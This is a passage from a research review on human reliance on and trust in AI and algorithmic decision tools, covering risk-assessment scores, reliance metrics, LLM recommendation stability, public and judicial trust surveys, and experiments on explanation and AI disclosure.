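Terranova and Ward recommended a revised tool whose factors come mostly from court and criminal records. In its highest risk category, 74 percent of people had no new arrest, compared with 78 percent in the category below and 97 percent in the lowest. The tool is informative, since it separates a 3 percent risk from a 26 percent risk, so the ACLU went too far when it argued that a tool which labels so many successful people high risk is "quite simply, useless". But the tool mostly helps identify who is safe to release. About one in five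 defendants in its trial had a new arrest, so a defendant in the top category has only about 1.4 times the average defendant's odds of one, which few judges would guess from the words "highest risk".

Printing the rate next to the label would correct much of this. The Pretrial Justice Institute's manual suggests wording for staff to give the judge, which compares the defendant with other Colorado defendants and states their average rates. This is better than a label alone, but it does not explain that "public safety" includes minor charges. The rates also go out of date and may not apply elsewhere. The tool's developers built it from 1,315 cases (Stanford Law School, 2019). Moore shows that people with the same score on the Public Safety Assessment reoffend at different rates in different places, so he wants each jurisdiction to test its tool on its own defendants.

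### Measuring how well people weigh advice

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) introduces two ratios for measuring whether people give AI advice the right weight. Relative AI reliance is how often people whose first answer was wrong switched to correct advice. Relative self-reliance is how often people whose first answer was right kept it despite wrong advice.

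Schemmer and colleagues measured the ratios in 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with AI advice. People who saw only the advice switched to the AI's answer in 30 percent of the cases where they should have, and kept their own answer in 72 percent of the cases where they should have. For a second group, who also saw which words had influenced the AI most, the figures were 39 and 69 percent. The drop from 72 to 69 percent was small enough to be due to chance.

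The researchers concluded that the first group had relied on the AI too little, but by Bayes' rule that group's choices may have been reasonable. The researchers had picked 16 reviews per person so that the AI was right about eight and wrong about eight, and they did not tell participants how accurate it was. On these reviews, the AI was as likely to call a genuine review fake as to call a fake one fake, so its advice had a likelihood ratio of 1. Someone who ignored the advice altogether would have scored zero on the first ratio, yet ignoring it was sensible for anyone who could not tell the good advice from the bad. The ratios measure how decisions turned out, which does not always reflect how well people used the information they had.

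Reporting both ratios, one for accepting correct advice and one for resisting wrong advice, keeps a gain in one from hiding a loss in the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples led people to accept more correct advice than explanations based on features of the case. But people who saw examples were also worse at resisting wrong advice than people who saw no explanation.

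An overall score for reliance can rise even if people get no better at telling good advice from bad. Suppose the advice is right in 80 cases out of 100, and an explanation persuades people to follow an additional 10 percent of both the correct and the incorrect advice. They gain eight correct decisions and lose two, so their score rises by six points. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) checked for this problem. Adding explanations raised its overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the effect on how often people followed the advice was not detectably different for correct and incorrect advice, so the gain is not evidence that people became better at telling them apart.

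*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates these two abilities mathematically. It considers only cases where the person and the AI disagree, and defines the person's reliance level as the share of those cases in which they choose the AI's answer. It then compares the person with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same case and both answers, and knows how likely each answer is to be right.

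In an invented example, an officer and a face-matching program disagree about 100 pairs of photographs. The program is right on 45 of the 50 well-lit pairs but only 10 of the 50 dim ones, and the officer is right whenever the program is wrong. The ideal decision-maker follows the program on the well-lit pairs and the officer on the dim ones, and gets 45 + 40 = 85 right. This means following the program on half the pairs, so the appropriate reliance level is 50 percent.

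Two officers can fall short of this for different reasons. Officer A always follows the program and gets 55 right. All 30 lost answers come from relying on it too much, because nobody who accepts every output can do better than 55. Guo and colleagues call this reliance loss. Officer B follows the program exactly half the time, which is the right amount, but does so on 25 well-lit and 25 dim pairs and gets 50 right, five fewer than Officer A. All 35 of Officer B's lost answers come from following the program on the wrong pairs, which is discrimination loss.

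The framework also measures how serious each mistake is. Rejecting the program's answer is a minor mistake if the officer's own answer was nearly as likely to be right, and a serious one if it was much less likely. A simple count of accepted and rejected advice treats both mistakes the same.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed three earlier experiments, separating how much people relied on an AI from how well they judged when to rely on it, and this changed what the results meant. In one experiment, people answered law school admission test questions with help from an AI. They followed it too often, and the original researchers suspected that this was why explanations did not help. The reanalysis found that following it too often lowered their performance very little. Nearly all the loss came from accepting the AI's answer on the wrong questions, so a general warning to trust it less would have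 been poor advice. In another experiment, people estimated whether defendants would be rearrested. Those who gave their own estimate before seeing the tool's came closer to the right level of reliance, but were slightly worse at recognising when the tool's estimate was better.

The third experiment, which used hotel reviews, told one group how accurate the AI was and highlighted the words that had influenced it for another. The two groups had similar reliance loss, but the first group had less discrimination loss. This is a little surprising, because an overall accuracy figure is the same for every review and cannot by itself show which answers are wrong. Perhaps people who knew that the AI was usually right deferred to it when they felt unsure and kept their own answer when they felt certain.

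Guo and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect performance figures to be more useful than explanations. An explanation is derived from the case and the AI's output, so an ideal reasoner who has both, and knows how often such outputs are right in such cases, can learn nothing more from it. Real users do not have that knowledge, so an explanation may still help them, for instance by revealing that a clerk mistyped the number of earlier convictions. But most users mainly lack knowledge of how the AI's answers relate to the truth, which an account of its reasoning does not provide. Guo and colleagues therefore suggest designing explanations that provide it.

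Their method is limited because it assumes a choice between two answers. A judge who thinks the risk is 20 percent and sees a score of 40 may instead settle on 30. The method also doesn't distinguish people who misjudged the AI from people who misjudged themselves.

Asking people how much they rely on a tool cannot replace either method. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), self-reported reliance explained only about 18 percent of the variation in how often people followed the AI's advice. People who reported relying on the AI more also tended to use its explanations more, while those who used the underlying evidence reported relying on it less.

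These measures so far provide little evidence about police officers or judges. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed tested ordinary people or online workers instead of specialists, and about a third used a simulated AI. Most also recorded only single encounters, whereas an officer who receives alerts every day may gain or lose trust in them over time.

### Advice with no answer to check

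All the calculations so far need cases in which someone eventually learns the truth. Raees and Papangelis point out that the usual measures assume a fixed right answer, but there often isn't one for the output of generative AI. If a judge asks a chatbot which of two conditions of release would suit a defendant better, there may be no right answer. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* studies moral and personal advice for this reason, and cites earlier evidence that AI advice can sway people's moral judgments even when it is inconsistent.

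*Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (Vardi and Sedoc, 2026) proposes testing how well a recommendation from a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots, survives changes to the question. Suppose someone asks an LLM whether a laptop or a tablet is better for college students. The researchers ask the model the same question ten more times. They then reword it without changing its meaning, for example by swapping the order of the options or asking which is worse. Next they try narrower questions, such as one about engineering students, and finally broader or neighbouring ones, such as one about high-school students.

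A recommendation's grade depends on what makes it change. If it changes when the user repeats or rewords the question, it gets the lowest of four grades, "no warrant". If it changes only for a narrower group, it is conditional, and the user must find out which group applies. If it changes only outside the original group, it is sound for the question asked but should not be applied beyond that group. If it never changes, it gets the highest grade.

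Vardi and Sedoc ran these tests on 100 everyday and professional questions with seven models. The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, got the lowest grade on 25 questions, and a small Llama model got it on 81. The models' stated confidence poorly predicted whether their answers would stay the same. Two models reported 100 percent confidence in their recommendations on whether a musician does better to sell 100 tickets for a 100-seat venue or 750 for a 1,000-seat venue, but those recommendations changed when the question was repeated and reworded. Another model reported only 45 percent confidence in its choice between Spanish and Russian as the more useful language to learn, yet it gave the same answer in every test.

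Failing the test is more informative than passing it. If a chatbot prefers whichever party's submissions come first, its preference is almost no evidence of who has the better case (its likelihood ratio is about 1). A judge could discover this by swapping the order and asking again. But a chatbot that gives the same answer each time may still be consistently biased. Vardi and Sedoc found that for six of the seven models, higher grades went with more agreement among people who answered the same questions. This is encouraging, but it does not show that the people were right. On 40 further questions that experts had graded in advance, the best model's grade matched the experts' 60 percent of the time. Vardi and Sedoc also warn that no set of tests can cover every reasonable variation, so a recommendation can earn a high grade because nobody tried the question that would have changed it.

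### The facts a user needs

The calculations require the six facts in the table below, fewer than the debate over black boxes might suggest. Only two concern how the tool works: what its output refers to and what information went into it. Neither requires knowing the formula, which becomes useful when a judge wants to know whether a particular mistake in the record would have changed the score. Two more facts concern the tool's performance. The last two concern where the tool is used and who uses it, so the supplier alone cannot provide them.

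| What the user needs to know | Example | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| What exactly the output refers to | "Risk" means any new charge, not violence | Workings |
| What information went into it | The score uses the criminal record that the judge has already read | Workings |
| How often the output appears when the claim is true, and how often when it is false | The software flags 80% of listed people and 0.1% of others | Performance |
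| How those rates vary between conditions and groups | Alerts are less reliable in poor light | Performance |
| How common the thing is where the tool is in use | 5 listed people among 10,000 passers-by, or 50 | The setting |
| How often the user is right without the tool | How well the officer can tell lookalikes apart | The user |

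## Surveys of the public and of judges

Opinion surveys measure confidence, so they bear directly on the claim that transparency raises it. They are less useful for learning what officials need to understand, because researchers usually ask people how well they understand AI and seldom test whether they know, for example, how often a camera's alerts are wrong.

### How much people say they trust AI

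For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries online between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. They did the work for the University of Melbourne and the professional services firm KPMG, which helped fund it. They randomly assigned each respondent one of four subjects: generative AI, AI in healthcare, AI in human resources (decisions about hiring and promotion), or AI in general. Respondents read a description of their subject and then said how willing they were to trust it, on a scale from "completely unwilling" to "completely willing".

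Overall, 46 percent were willing to trust AI, 35 percent were unwilling, and 19 percent were neither. The survey's headline figure of 54 percent who are "wary" of trusting AI includes the undecided. It would be just as accurate to say that 65 percent are not unwilling to trust it. More people, 58 percent, considered AI systems trustworthy, so some evidently consider AI trustworthy but are still not willing to rely on it. Seventy-two percent accepted its use at least moderately.

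People trusted AI most in healthcare (52 percent) and least in human resources (42 percent). The four subjects did not include policing or the courts. Human resources is the closest to them, because there too someone uses a computer's output to make a decision about another person.

Other surveys suggest that people are especially doubtful about AI in criminal justice. Stanford HAI's yearly *AI Index Report 2026* reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 American adults from August 2024. Only 19 percent expected AI to have a positive effect on the criminal justice system over the next 20 years, compared with 44 percent for medical care. Pew also surveyed 1,013 AI experts, who were more optimistic about both but still less so about criminal justice (32 percent) than medical care (84 percent). In an older British survey by the RSA, a charity, and the polling company YouGov, 60 percent of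 people opposed automated decision systems in criminal justice. Only 9 percent had known that such systems were used there, so most of those opposed had only just learned of the practice.

### Trusting AI, companies and governments

People answer differently when asked about an organisation instead of the technology. In spring 2025 the polling company Ipsos surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries. Stanford HAI reports that 54 percent trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly, while 48 percent trusted that companies using AI would protect their personal data.

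People can trust a government to regulate AI without trusting it to use AI well. OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) reports on trust in government use of AI, based on a 2025 survey of people in OECD countries, most of which are wealthy. Respondents rated, from 0 to 10, their confidence that government agencies using AI in the future would achieve each of six outcomes. The share giving a score of 6 or more was highest for tailoring services better to individual needs (43 percent) and reducing costs (42 percent). It was lower for keeping humans in control of critical decisions (37 percent), treating people fairly (35 percent), being open about how and where agencies use AI (34 percent), and protecting personal information (32 percent).

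The table puts some of these figures side by side. The surveys covered different countries, so small differences between them mean little.

| What people judged | Positive answers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| AI in healthcare | 52% willing to trust it | Gillespie and colleagues |
| AI in hiring and promotion | 42% willing to trust it | Gillespie and colleagues |
| Companies that use AI | 48% trust them to protect personal data | Ipsos, in Stanford HAI |
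| Their government as a regulator of AI | 54% trust it to regulate responsibly | Ipsos, in Stanford HAI |
| Government agencies as users of AI | 43% confident of better-tailored services | OECD |
| Government agencies as users of AI | 34% confident of openness about AI | OECD |

In the OECD survey, 35 percent of respondents were confident in none of the six outcomes, the most common result. OECD calls these people "very skeptical", but the label is too strong for some of them because the group includes anyone who answered 5, the neutral option, or "do not know" to every question. Those two answers made up as much as a quarter of responses on some questions, so some of the apparent distrust is probably a lack of opinion.

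Results from Norway show how much these choices matter. Gillespie and colleagues found that at least 65 percent of Norwegians were confident in their government to develop and use AI in the public's interest. In the OECD survey, more than 40 percent of Norwegians were confident of none of the six outcomes. The two results are compatible because Gillespie and colleagues counted "moderate confidence" as confidence, and a moderately confident person might well give a 5 on the OECD's scale. Across all the advanced economies in the Melbourne survey, 58 percent of people had at least moderate confidence in their government's use of AI, but only 26 percent had high confidence.

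Changing a single word in a survey question may change the results. In the Ipsos survey, 31 percent of Americans said they trusted their government to regulate AI "responsibly", the lowest share in any of the 30 countries. When Pew asked that spring about regulating AI "effectively", 44 percent of Americans expressed trust and 47 percent distrust. The pollsters also recruited their samples differently, so wording may not explain the whole 13-point gap.

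Americans seem to trust themselves more than almost any institution to use AI responsibly. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) gives net scores for this trust, which are positive when more people trust than distrust. Respondents gave themselves +16 and their families +7. AI companies scored −14 and large technology companies −18, and the federal government scored lower than both groups of companies. If people feel this way about the government, they are inclined to doubt what a police force publishes about its cameras, which is the problem Felzmann and colleagues raised about disclosure by distrusted organisations.

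### Why trust is higher in emerging economies

In the Melbourne survey, 57 percent of people in emerging economies were willing to trust AI, compared with 39 percent in advanced ones. Nigeria had the highest share, at 79 percent, and Finland the lowest, at 25 percent.

Gillespie and colleagues suggest that AI can help people more in emerging economies because it can fill gaps that richer countries have already filled. A program that helps diagnose illness, for example, is more useful where doctors are scarce. Their data fit this idea, since 82 percent of people in emerging economies said they had seen or experienced benefits from AI, compared with 65 percent elsewhere. But people who already like AI may be quicker to notice its benefits.

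The samples may explain part of the gap. Online surveys reach only people who are online, and in poorer countries these people tend to be younger, more urban and better educated than the rest of the population. Stanford HAI gives Nigeria as an example. *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (2025), a summary by the Melbourne researchers, reports that the differences between economies remain after adjusting for age and education. This makes sampling less likely to explain the whole gap but does not rule it out, because the adjustment cannot show how people without internet access would have answered.

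People in some countries may also be more likely to agree with whatever a survey puts to them. This is probably not the main cause of higher trust in emerging economies, because it should also raise reported worry about AI, and only 56 percent of people there felt at least moderately worried, compared with 64 percent in advanced economies. In China, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which all have high trust, people may also be afraid to criticise a technology that the government promotes. That explanation fits Nigeria and India less well, since they hold competitive elections and have higher trust than all four.

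Wealth does not fully explain why trust differs between countries, since more than half of people in Norway, Spain, Israel and Singapore were willing to trust AI. Higher trust in some countries probably reflects a mixture of real benefits, greater confidence in institutions and unrepresentative samples, but nobody has measured how much each contributes. Courts and police forces can therefore learn little about the public they serve from a global average.

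### What people say would raise their trust

Gillespie and colleagues described eight safeguards and asked people whether each would make them more willing to trust an AI system.

| Safeguard | Would be more willing to trust |
|---|---|
| People can opt out of having their data used | 86% |
| Someone monitors the system's accuracy and reliability | 84% |
| Organisations train employees in responsible and safe use | 84% |
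| A human can correct, override or challenge the output | 84% |
| Laws, regulations or policies govern its use | 84% |
| The system adheres to international AI standards | 83% |
| It is clear who is accountable if something goes wrong | 82% |
| An independent third party gives assurance about the system | 74% |

The list does not include telling people that a system is in use or explaining its outputs, so transparency's rank is unknown. The nearest item is monitoring accuracy, but an organisation can monitor accuracy without publishing the results. Independent assurance came last, which is some evidence against the argument that openness earns trust by letting outsiders check a system. Perhaps people do not know who these third parties would be, or suspect that the organisation would choose and pay them. Staff training ranked high, which gives some support to linking the two claims, since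 people may trust a tool more if they believe its users understand it.

The order of the items probably matters less than how similar their levels of agreement are. Respondents judged each safeguard separately and gave up nothing by agreeing, so most people agreed with almost everything. A survey that made them choose between an explanation and an opt-out, or accept lower accuracy to get either one, would be more informative. The question also doesn't measure how much more willing respondents would be, so someone who moved from "completely unwilling" to "unwilling" could truthfully agree.

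Ipsos found that 79 percent of people agreed that products and services using AI should have to disclose it. This shows that people want disclosure, but not that disclosure would raise their trust. A shopper may want AI products labeled so that they can avoid them, and a defendant may want to know about a risk score to challenge it. People can also be wrong about how they would react to information they do not yet have. Experimenters avoid this problem by giving the information to some people and not to others.

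Gillespie and colleagues found that confidence in institutions and existing safeguards was by far the strongest predictor of trust. Their statistical model analyzed several influences together and gave larger weights to stronger links. Confidence in institutions and safeguards had a weight of 0.62, compared with 0.23 for the expected benefits of AI, 0.11 for knowledge of AI, and −0.08 for concern about its risks. In a similar OECD analysis, the strongest predictor by far of optimism about AI in government was confidence that the government would regulate new technologies appropriately.

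These results fit the view that "trust in AI" is largely trust in the people behind it, but some of the link is automatic because the questions overlap so much. A person who is confident that companies and governments will use AI in the public's interest has come close to saying that they trust AI. Neither team tested whether changing people's confidence in an institution would also change their trust in AI.

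### Citizens' juries on accuracy and explanation

Unlike a survey, which collects first reactions, a citizens' jury asks a small group of ordinary people to hear evidence and discuss it before reaching a view. Two such juries met in February and March 2019, one in Coventry and one in Manchester, as British officials prepared guidance on explaining AI decisions. According to Participedia, an online catalogue of public participation projects, each jury had 18 members, recruited through advertisements to represent a cross-section of the public, and sat for five days. After two days of evidence from four expert witnesses, the jurors considered how to weigh accuracy against explanation in four situations: diagnosing a stroke, matching kidneys to transplant patients, shortlisting job applicants, and making a decision in criminal justice.

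According to HeRC, a health research centre in Manchester, both juries strongly favoured accuracy over explanation in the two medical cases. They thought speed was essential for diagnosing a stroke but not for transplants, so urgency cannot be the only reason for their choice. In recruitment and criminal justice, they wanted explanations. An applicant who learns why an employer rejected them can do something about it next time, and jurors thought criminal justice needed explanations to prove that there was no bias. *Project ExplAIn* (2019), by the UK's data protection regulator (ICO) and its national institute for data science (The Alan Turing Institute), likewise found that the importance of an explanation depends on context.

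Most jurors also agreed that, as a general rule, organisations need not explain an automated decision if people would not usually explain the same decision made by a human. This sets a high standard for courts, because judges ordinarily give reasons for their decisions.

The 36 jurors were too few to represent a country, and five days with experts made them better informed than most people. Their views are therefore a poor measure of current public opinion, but their reasons are useful and can be assessed on their merits. The worry about bias is a sound reason for openness, but explaining a single decision doesn't address it, because bias is a pattern across many cases. If a tool overestimates the risk for everyone of a defendant's ethnicity, the defendant could still receive a reasonable explanation of their own score. Only error rates for each group would reveal the problem.

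If Garrett and Rudin are right that readable models predict as well as secret ones, the choice the organisers gave the jurors may also be unnecessary for risk scores.

### Does knowing more about AI make people trust it?

The share of people who say they understand AI depends heavily on the question. In the Ipsos survey, 68 percent agreed that they had a good understanding of what AI is. About half of the people in the Melbourne survey felt they understood AI and when and how organisations use it. In the OECD survey, 40 percent said they could explain AI to someone else. These answers measure confidence more than knowledge, and someone may be able to explain AI in general without knowing that a "high risk" label can apply to a group in which most people do not reoffend.

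People who say they know more about AI generally trust it more. The OECD found that about three in ten people who could explain AI were confident of at least five of the six outcomes for government use, compared with about two in ten of those with only a general idea of AI and about one in ten of those unfamiliar with it. Gillespie and colleagues also found higher trust among people who knew more, using a slightly better measure that also tested whether people knew that common technologies use AI.

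A survey taken at one time cannot show whether teaching people about AI would make them trust it, although Gillespie and colleagues write that knowledge "influences" trust. Trust could instead lead to knowledge, since people who trust AI use it more and learn about it by using it. Education could also produce both, since graduates report more knowledge of AI and more trust in it. The researchers based the arrows from knowledge to trust in their model on earlier theory, not on the data.

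Over time, however, people became less willing to rely on AI even as more of them used it at work. The Melbourne team had surveyed 17 of the same countries in late 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. By the second survey, the share of employees who used AI at work had risen from 54 to 67 percent. But the share of people willing to rely on AI had fallen from 52 to 43 percent, and the share worried about it had risen from 49 to 62 percent. Gillespie and colleagues think people had learned more about what AI can and cannot do, and that employees who had seen chatbots make things up had sensibly lowered their expectations.

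If so, people who knew less had been more receptive because they had not yet encountered AI's errors. The evidence for this is indirect. The two surveys questioned different people, so nobody knows whether those who learned the most were the ones who lost trust, and alarming news stories could also have lowered trust. The explanation is still plausible, and it fits the correlation if familiarity makes AI less strange while experience of its mistakes makes people more careful. A course on facial recognition might then raise officers' trust if it explains what the technology is, but lower their trust if it teaches how often the technology fails.

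### People who use AI's outputs at work

Gillespie and colleagues also surveyed employees of all kinds. They found that 53 percent were willing to trust AI for work and 47 percent had some training or education in AI. Among employees who used it, 66 percent admitted to having relied on its output without evaluating it, 42 percent at least sometimes and the rest only rarely. Fifty-six percent said that AI had led them to make mistakes in their work. People tend to under-report behaviour that looks bad, so the true figures may be higher. It seems that workers can rely on AI more than their stated trust would justify, which is consistent with Lee and See's distinction between trust and reliance.

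*Judging Risk* (Garrett and Monahan, 2020) reports an anonymous postal survey of all 161 judges of Virginia's circuit courts, which try the state's serious criminal cases. The survey ran from November 2017 to January 2018 and received 85 replies. It concerned the Nonviolent Risk Assessment, a points-based form for people convicted of certain drug and property offences whom sentencing guidelines would otherwise send to jail or prison. The form recommends an alternative, such as probation or drug treatment, for anyone who scores below a threshold. Judges are free to ignore the recommendation.

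This tool is unusually open. The form is public and simple, it uses a handful of facts such as age, gender and criminal record, and the state commission that designed it has tested it on offenders in Virginia. The judges' answers suggest that openness is not enough to make users confident in a tool, even when most are well disposed towards it. Eight in ten thought that sentences for these offenders should take account of the risk of another crime, and eight in ten described themselves as familiar or very familiar with the tool. But only about half always or almost always considered its result, and another third usually did. One judge admitted to paying it very little attention, adding, "I also don't go to psychics." About half relied equally on the tool and their own experience, while a third relied mainly on experience.

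Judges departed from the score partly because they distrusted it and partly because they had too few alternatives to prison. Seven in ten rated the alternatives in their area as less than adequate, and another 5 percent said that there were virtually none. Three-quarters said that more alternatives would change their sentences. One reported that the local mental health service took 13 weeks to offer a first interview. A judge may believe that a defendant is low risk and still have nowhere to send them. Explaining the score better would not solve this problem, and anyone who measured trust by how often judges followed the tool would mistake a shortage of treatment for a lack of trust.

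Six in ten of the judges believed that judges would grant more alternatives if they had to give written reasons for refusing one to a low-risk offender, but two-thirds opposed such a rule, some because of the extra paperwork.

Self-reports like these can be inaccurate, and Virginia's sentencing records show that judges use the tool very unevenly. Nearly half of the judges did not reply, and those with little interest in risk assessment may have been the least likely to. Other surveys had broadly similar results. Garrett and Monahan describe Steven Chanenson and Jordan Hyatt's survey of an unrepresentative sample of 137 judges in 37 states. Many of those judges knew about risk assessment but thought their own judgment was more accurate. They were more comfortable using a score to release low-risk people than to imprison high-risk ones. In a survey about juvenile courts in four states, half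 of the judges and probation officers said they frequently overrode recommendations from such tools.

Nobody tested the Virginia judges' knowledge of the tool, so it is hard to say what they meant by "familiar". Garrett and Monahan asked the state commission what training judges receive on the tool and learned that it was two slides in a 26-slide presentation for new judges. The slides briefly describe the tool and state that alternative sentences are possible and that following the recommendation is optional. A judge weighing a score would need to know more than that. For example, a judge could be thoroughly familiar with the form without knowing that "low risk" meant different things for different offences. When the commission tested the tool again in 2012, 12 percent of low-risk drug offenders had a new conviction for a serious crime within three years of release, compared with 44 percent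 of those with higher scores. For theft and fraud the difference was much smaller, at 19 and 38 percent.

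## Experiments on whether transparency raises citizens' trust

To test whether explaining a decision makes people trust it more, researchers randomly choose which participants receive an explanation. Participants typically read a short made-up case, called a vignette, in which a computer refuses someone's application. Some also read the reason for the refusal, and everyone then rates how much they trust the decision or the agency behind it. Because the groups were chosen at random, a difference in trust between them that is too large to be luck must come from the explanation.

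### Access to the algorithm, or a reason for the decision

Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, used this design to compare two kinds of transparency. Accessibility is whether outsiders can get at the algorithm, and explainability is whether people can learn why it produced its result. The experiment covered a refused visa, where officials have little discretion, and a suspicion of welfare fraud, where they have much more.

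Explanation affected trust more than access to the algorithm did. Some of the effect extended to trust in the human decision-maker as well as the algorithm. However, the effects varied between the two cases, so an agency can't assume that what reassures visa applicants will reassure people it suspects of fraud. The weaker result for access suggests that governments that publish their algorithms to win trust may do little to reassure anyone except experts, even though letting experts inspect an algorithm may be the best way to find its faults.

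Fang, Zhou and Chen (2025), in *A Replication of "Explaining Why the Computer Says No"*, repeated the experiment with mixed results. They confirmed Grimmelikhuijsen's finding that explanation raises trust, which suggests that it can do so in more than one culture. But in their experiment access mattered too. The results on access may differ because access, unlike an explanation, reassures people only if they expect someone competent and independent to use it, and that expectation probably varies from place to place.

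*Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (Nieuwenhuizen and colleagues, 2024) reports two representative survey experiments with a mock version of a system that the Dutch police use to give members of the public automated recommendations. The first, with 717 people, tested an explanation of the procedure, an explanation of the reasons, and both together. All three raised trust and made people more likely to follow the recommendation. The second, with 1,005 people, tested specific instructions for getting the service they wanted. The researchers concluded that every form of explanation increases trust, perhaps because people appreciate the government's effort to explain, whatever the explanation contains.

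This is good evidence about a police service that gives people advice, but weaker evidence about a camera that identifies people in a crowd, because someone who asks the police for help has less to fear from the answer than someone in the crowd has from being identified.

*Explaining Algorithms* (Boulu-Reshef and Louafi, 2026) also found that explanations reliably made people more willing to accept algorithms. The gain came mainly from more favourable attitudes towards the systems, and less from changes in what people believed about them. Worries about privacy persisted. Explaining how a system uses personal data does not address an objection to its having the data at all.

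### Explanations without content

If people respond to the effort of explaining, an explanation with no content might work as well as a good one. The Dutch explanations all had some content, so they can't show whether this is true. Henning and Langenbach (2024) tested it in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* with 4,250 people in Germany. Participants read official letters about a refugee's request to move to another reception centre, a mother's application for a daycare place, and a student's application for a master's programme. They then rated on seven-point scales how fair the decision was and how appropriately the authority had treated the applicant. Fairness is not the same as trust, but according to procedural fairness theory, perceived fairness should lead to trust.

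The daycare letter, which refused the mother a place, came in five versions. One gave no reason. Another said only that the authority allocated places under "the applicable regulations". A third stated the general rule of offering care close to home according to the capacity of the centres she had chosen. The last two added details of her own case. The fourth said that those centres had no free place, and the fifth said that she might have got one if she had considered centres further away. Some participants saw letters signed by an official, and others saw letters stating that the decision was fully automated.

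The table shows how each version changed the average fairness rating, compared with a signed letter that gave no reason. The figures combine all three cases and adjust for participants' age, gender, education and parenthood.

| What the letter contained | Signed by an official | Described as automated |
|---|---|---|
| No reason | 0 | −0.58 |
| "Applicable regulations" only | +0.40 | −0.28 |
| The general rule | +0.34 | −0.10 |
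| The rule, and what would have changed the decision | +0.74 | +0.53 |
| The rule, and the reason for this decision | +0.82 | +0.64 |

The empty sentence about regulations helped about half as much as a specific reason in signed letters, and about a quarter as much in automated letters. For the master's programme, it did about as well as a specific reason when the letter was signed. Specific reasons generally worked better, though, and the difference was largest when a machine had made the decision.

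Participants had no way to check the reasons, which makes this result less reassuring. They would have rated the daycare letter just as highly if the centres had actually had free places. Henning and Langenbach varied how specific a reason was but not whether it was true, so their experiment can't show whether any of the extra approval was warranted under Jacovi and Miller's test.

People can reasonably trust an agency more just because it makes the effort to explain its decisions. Suppose that 90 percent of careful agencies explain their decisions and only 45 percent of careless ones do. An explanation is then evidence that the agency is careful, with a likelihood ratio of 2, even if nobody reads it. But once careless agencies learn that a stock sentence raises approval, or a law requires one, they will all include it. The ratio then falls to about 1, and anyone still reassured by the explanation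 is mistaken. A false but specific reason is almost as easy to write as a stock sentence, so specific reasons could also stop being evidence of care unless someone checks them.

*Credit where credit is due* (2025), published by the UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), describes an experiment on explaining AI's role in credit decisions. Extra information about an algorithm's inner workings could make consumers less able to challenge errors, even though they might welcome the information. The FCA therefore advises firms to test their explanations on consumers, and adds that results will depend on the context. Measuring only trust would not have revealed this harm, and might have made the explanation look successful.

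Schoeffer, Kuehl and Machowski (2022), in *There Is Not Enough Information*, also studied loans. They gave some participants a list of the factors behind an automated decision and gave others the same list plus further explanations, such as how much each factor counted. The amount of information affected how well informed people felt, and people who felt better informed considered the system more trustworthy. Random assignment supports only the first link. The second is a correlation, which may arise because trusting people are more easily satisfied with the information they get. The paper also cites earlier research in which some people considered an algorithm less fair once they understood it, because it applied a standard of fairness that differed from theirs. The Dutch public reacted similarly to SyRI.

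### Disclosing that AI was used

The results are very different when people are told only that someone used AI. Schilke and Reimann (2025) tested this kind of disclosure across many tasks and roles in *The Transparency Dilemma*. Their 13 experiments involved more than 5,000 people, and disclosure lowered trust in every experiment, according to Ober (2025) in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, a University of Arizona news article. Students trusted a professor 16 percent less after learning that the professor graded with AI. Investors trusted firms 18 percent less when advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20 percent less. Trust still fell when people were told that AI had only proofread the work or that a human had reviewed it.

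Trust fell even among people who knew AI well and used it often. In a review of this research, *LLM or Human?* (2026) notes that the drop was smaller among people who viewed AI favourably or were confident in its accuracy.

A follow-up, Schilke and Reimann's *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), looks at why this happens. In its main experiment, 94 people imagined working in a warehouse and read a letter in which the managing director dismissed a colleague. Some learned that the director had drafted the letter with ChatGPT, while the others saw only a spinning loading symbol. Average trust in the director was 2.38 in the first group and 2.81 in the second. This gap is 0.46 standard deviations, which means that if you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had heard nothing about AI would trust the director more about 63 percent of the time. With so few participants,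 the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice as large, but a second experiment found the same pattern.

According to the researchers, trust drops because disclosure makes the director's way of working seem abnormal, which leads people to doubt the director's commitment and sincerity. If so, the drop should shrink as AI becomes a normal part of the job. The evidence for this sequence is weaker than the evidence for the drop, because the experimenters assigned the disclosure at random but only measured the doubts. A dismissal letter is also an extreme case, since many people would expect a manager to write it personally. They might mind less if an officer used a chatbot to draft a report about a stolen bicycle.

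These findings seem to contradict the experiments on explanation because the two groups of studies make different comparisons. In the explanation experiments, everyone knows that a computer is involved and some people learn more about it, whereas in the disclosure experiments only some people learn that a computer is involved. Henning and Langenbach's table shows both effects. For unexplained decisions (top row), a statement that the decision was automated lowers the fairness rating by 0.58. For automated decisions (right-hand column), a specific reason raises it by 1.22. An authority that replaced unexplained human decisions with well-explained automated ones would therefore raise its fairness rating by 0.64.

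The same table shows how much a dishonest authority could gain by having an official sign letters about decisions a computer had made. The gain is 0.58 when the letter gives no reason and 0.18 when it gives a specific one, so giving specific reasons makes it less tempting to hide the computer's role.

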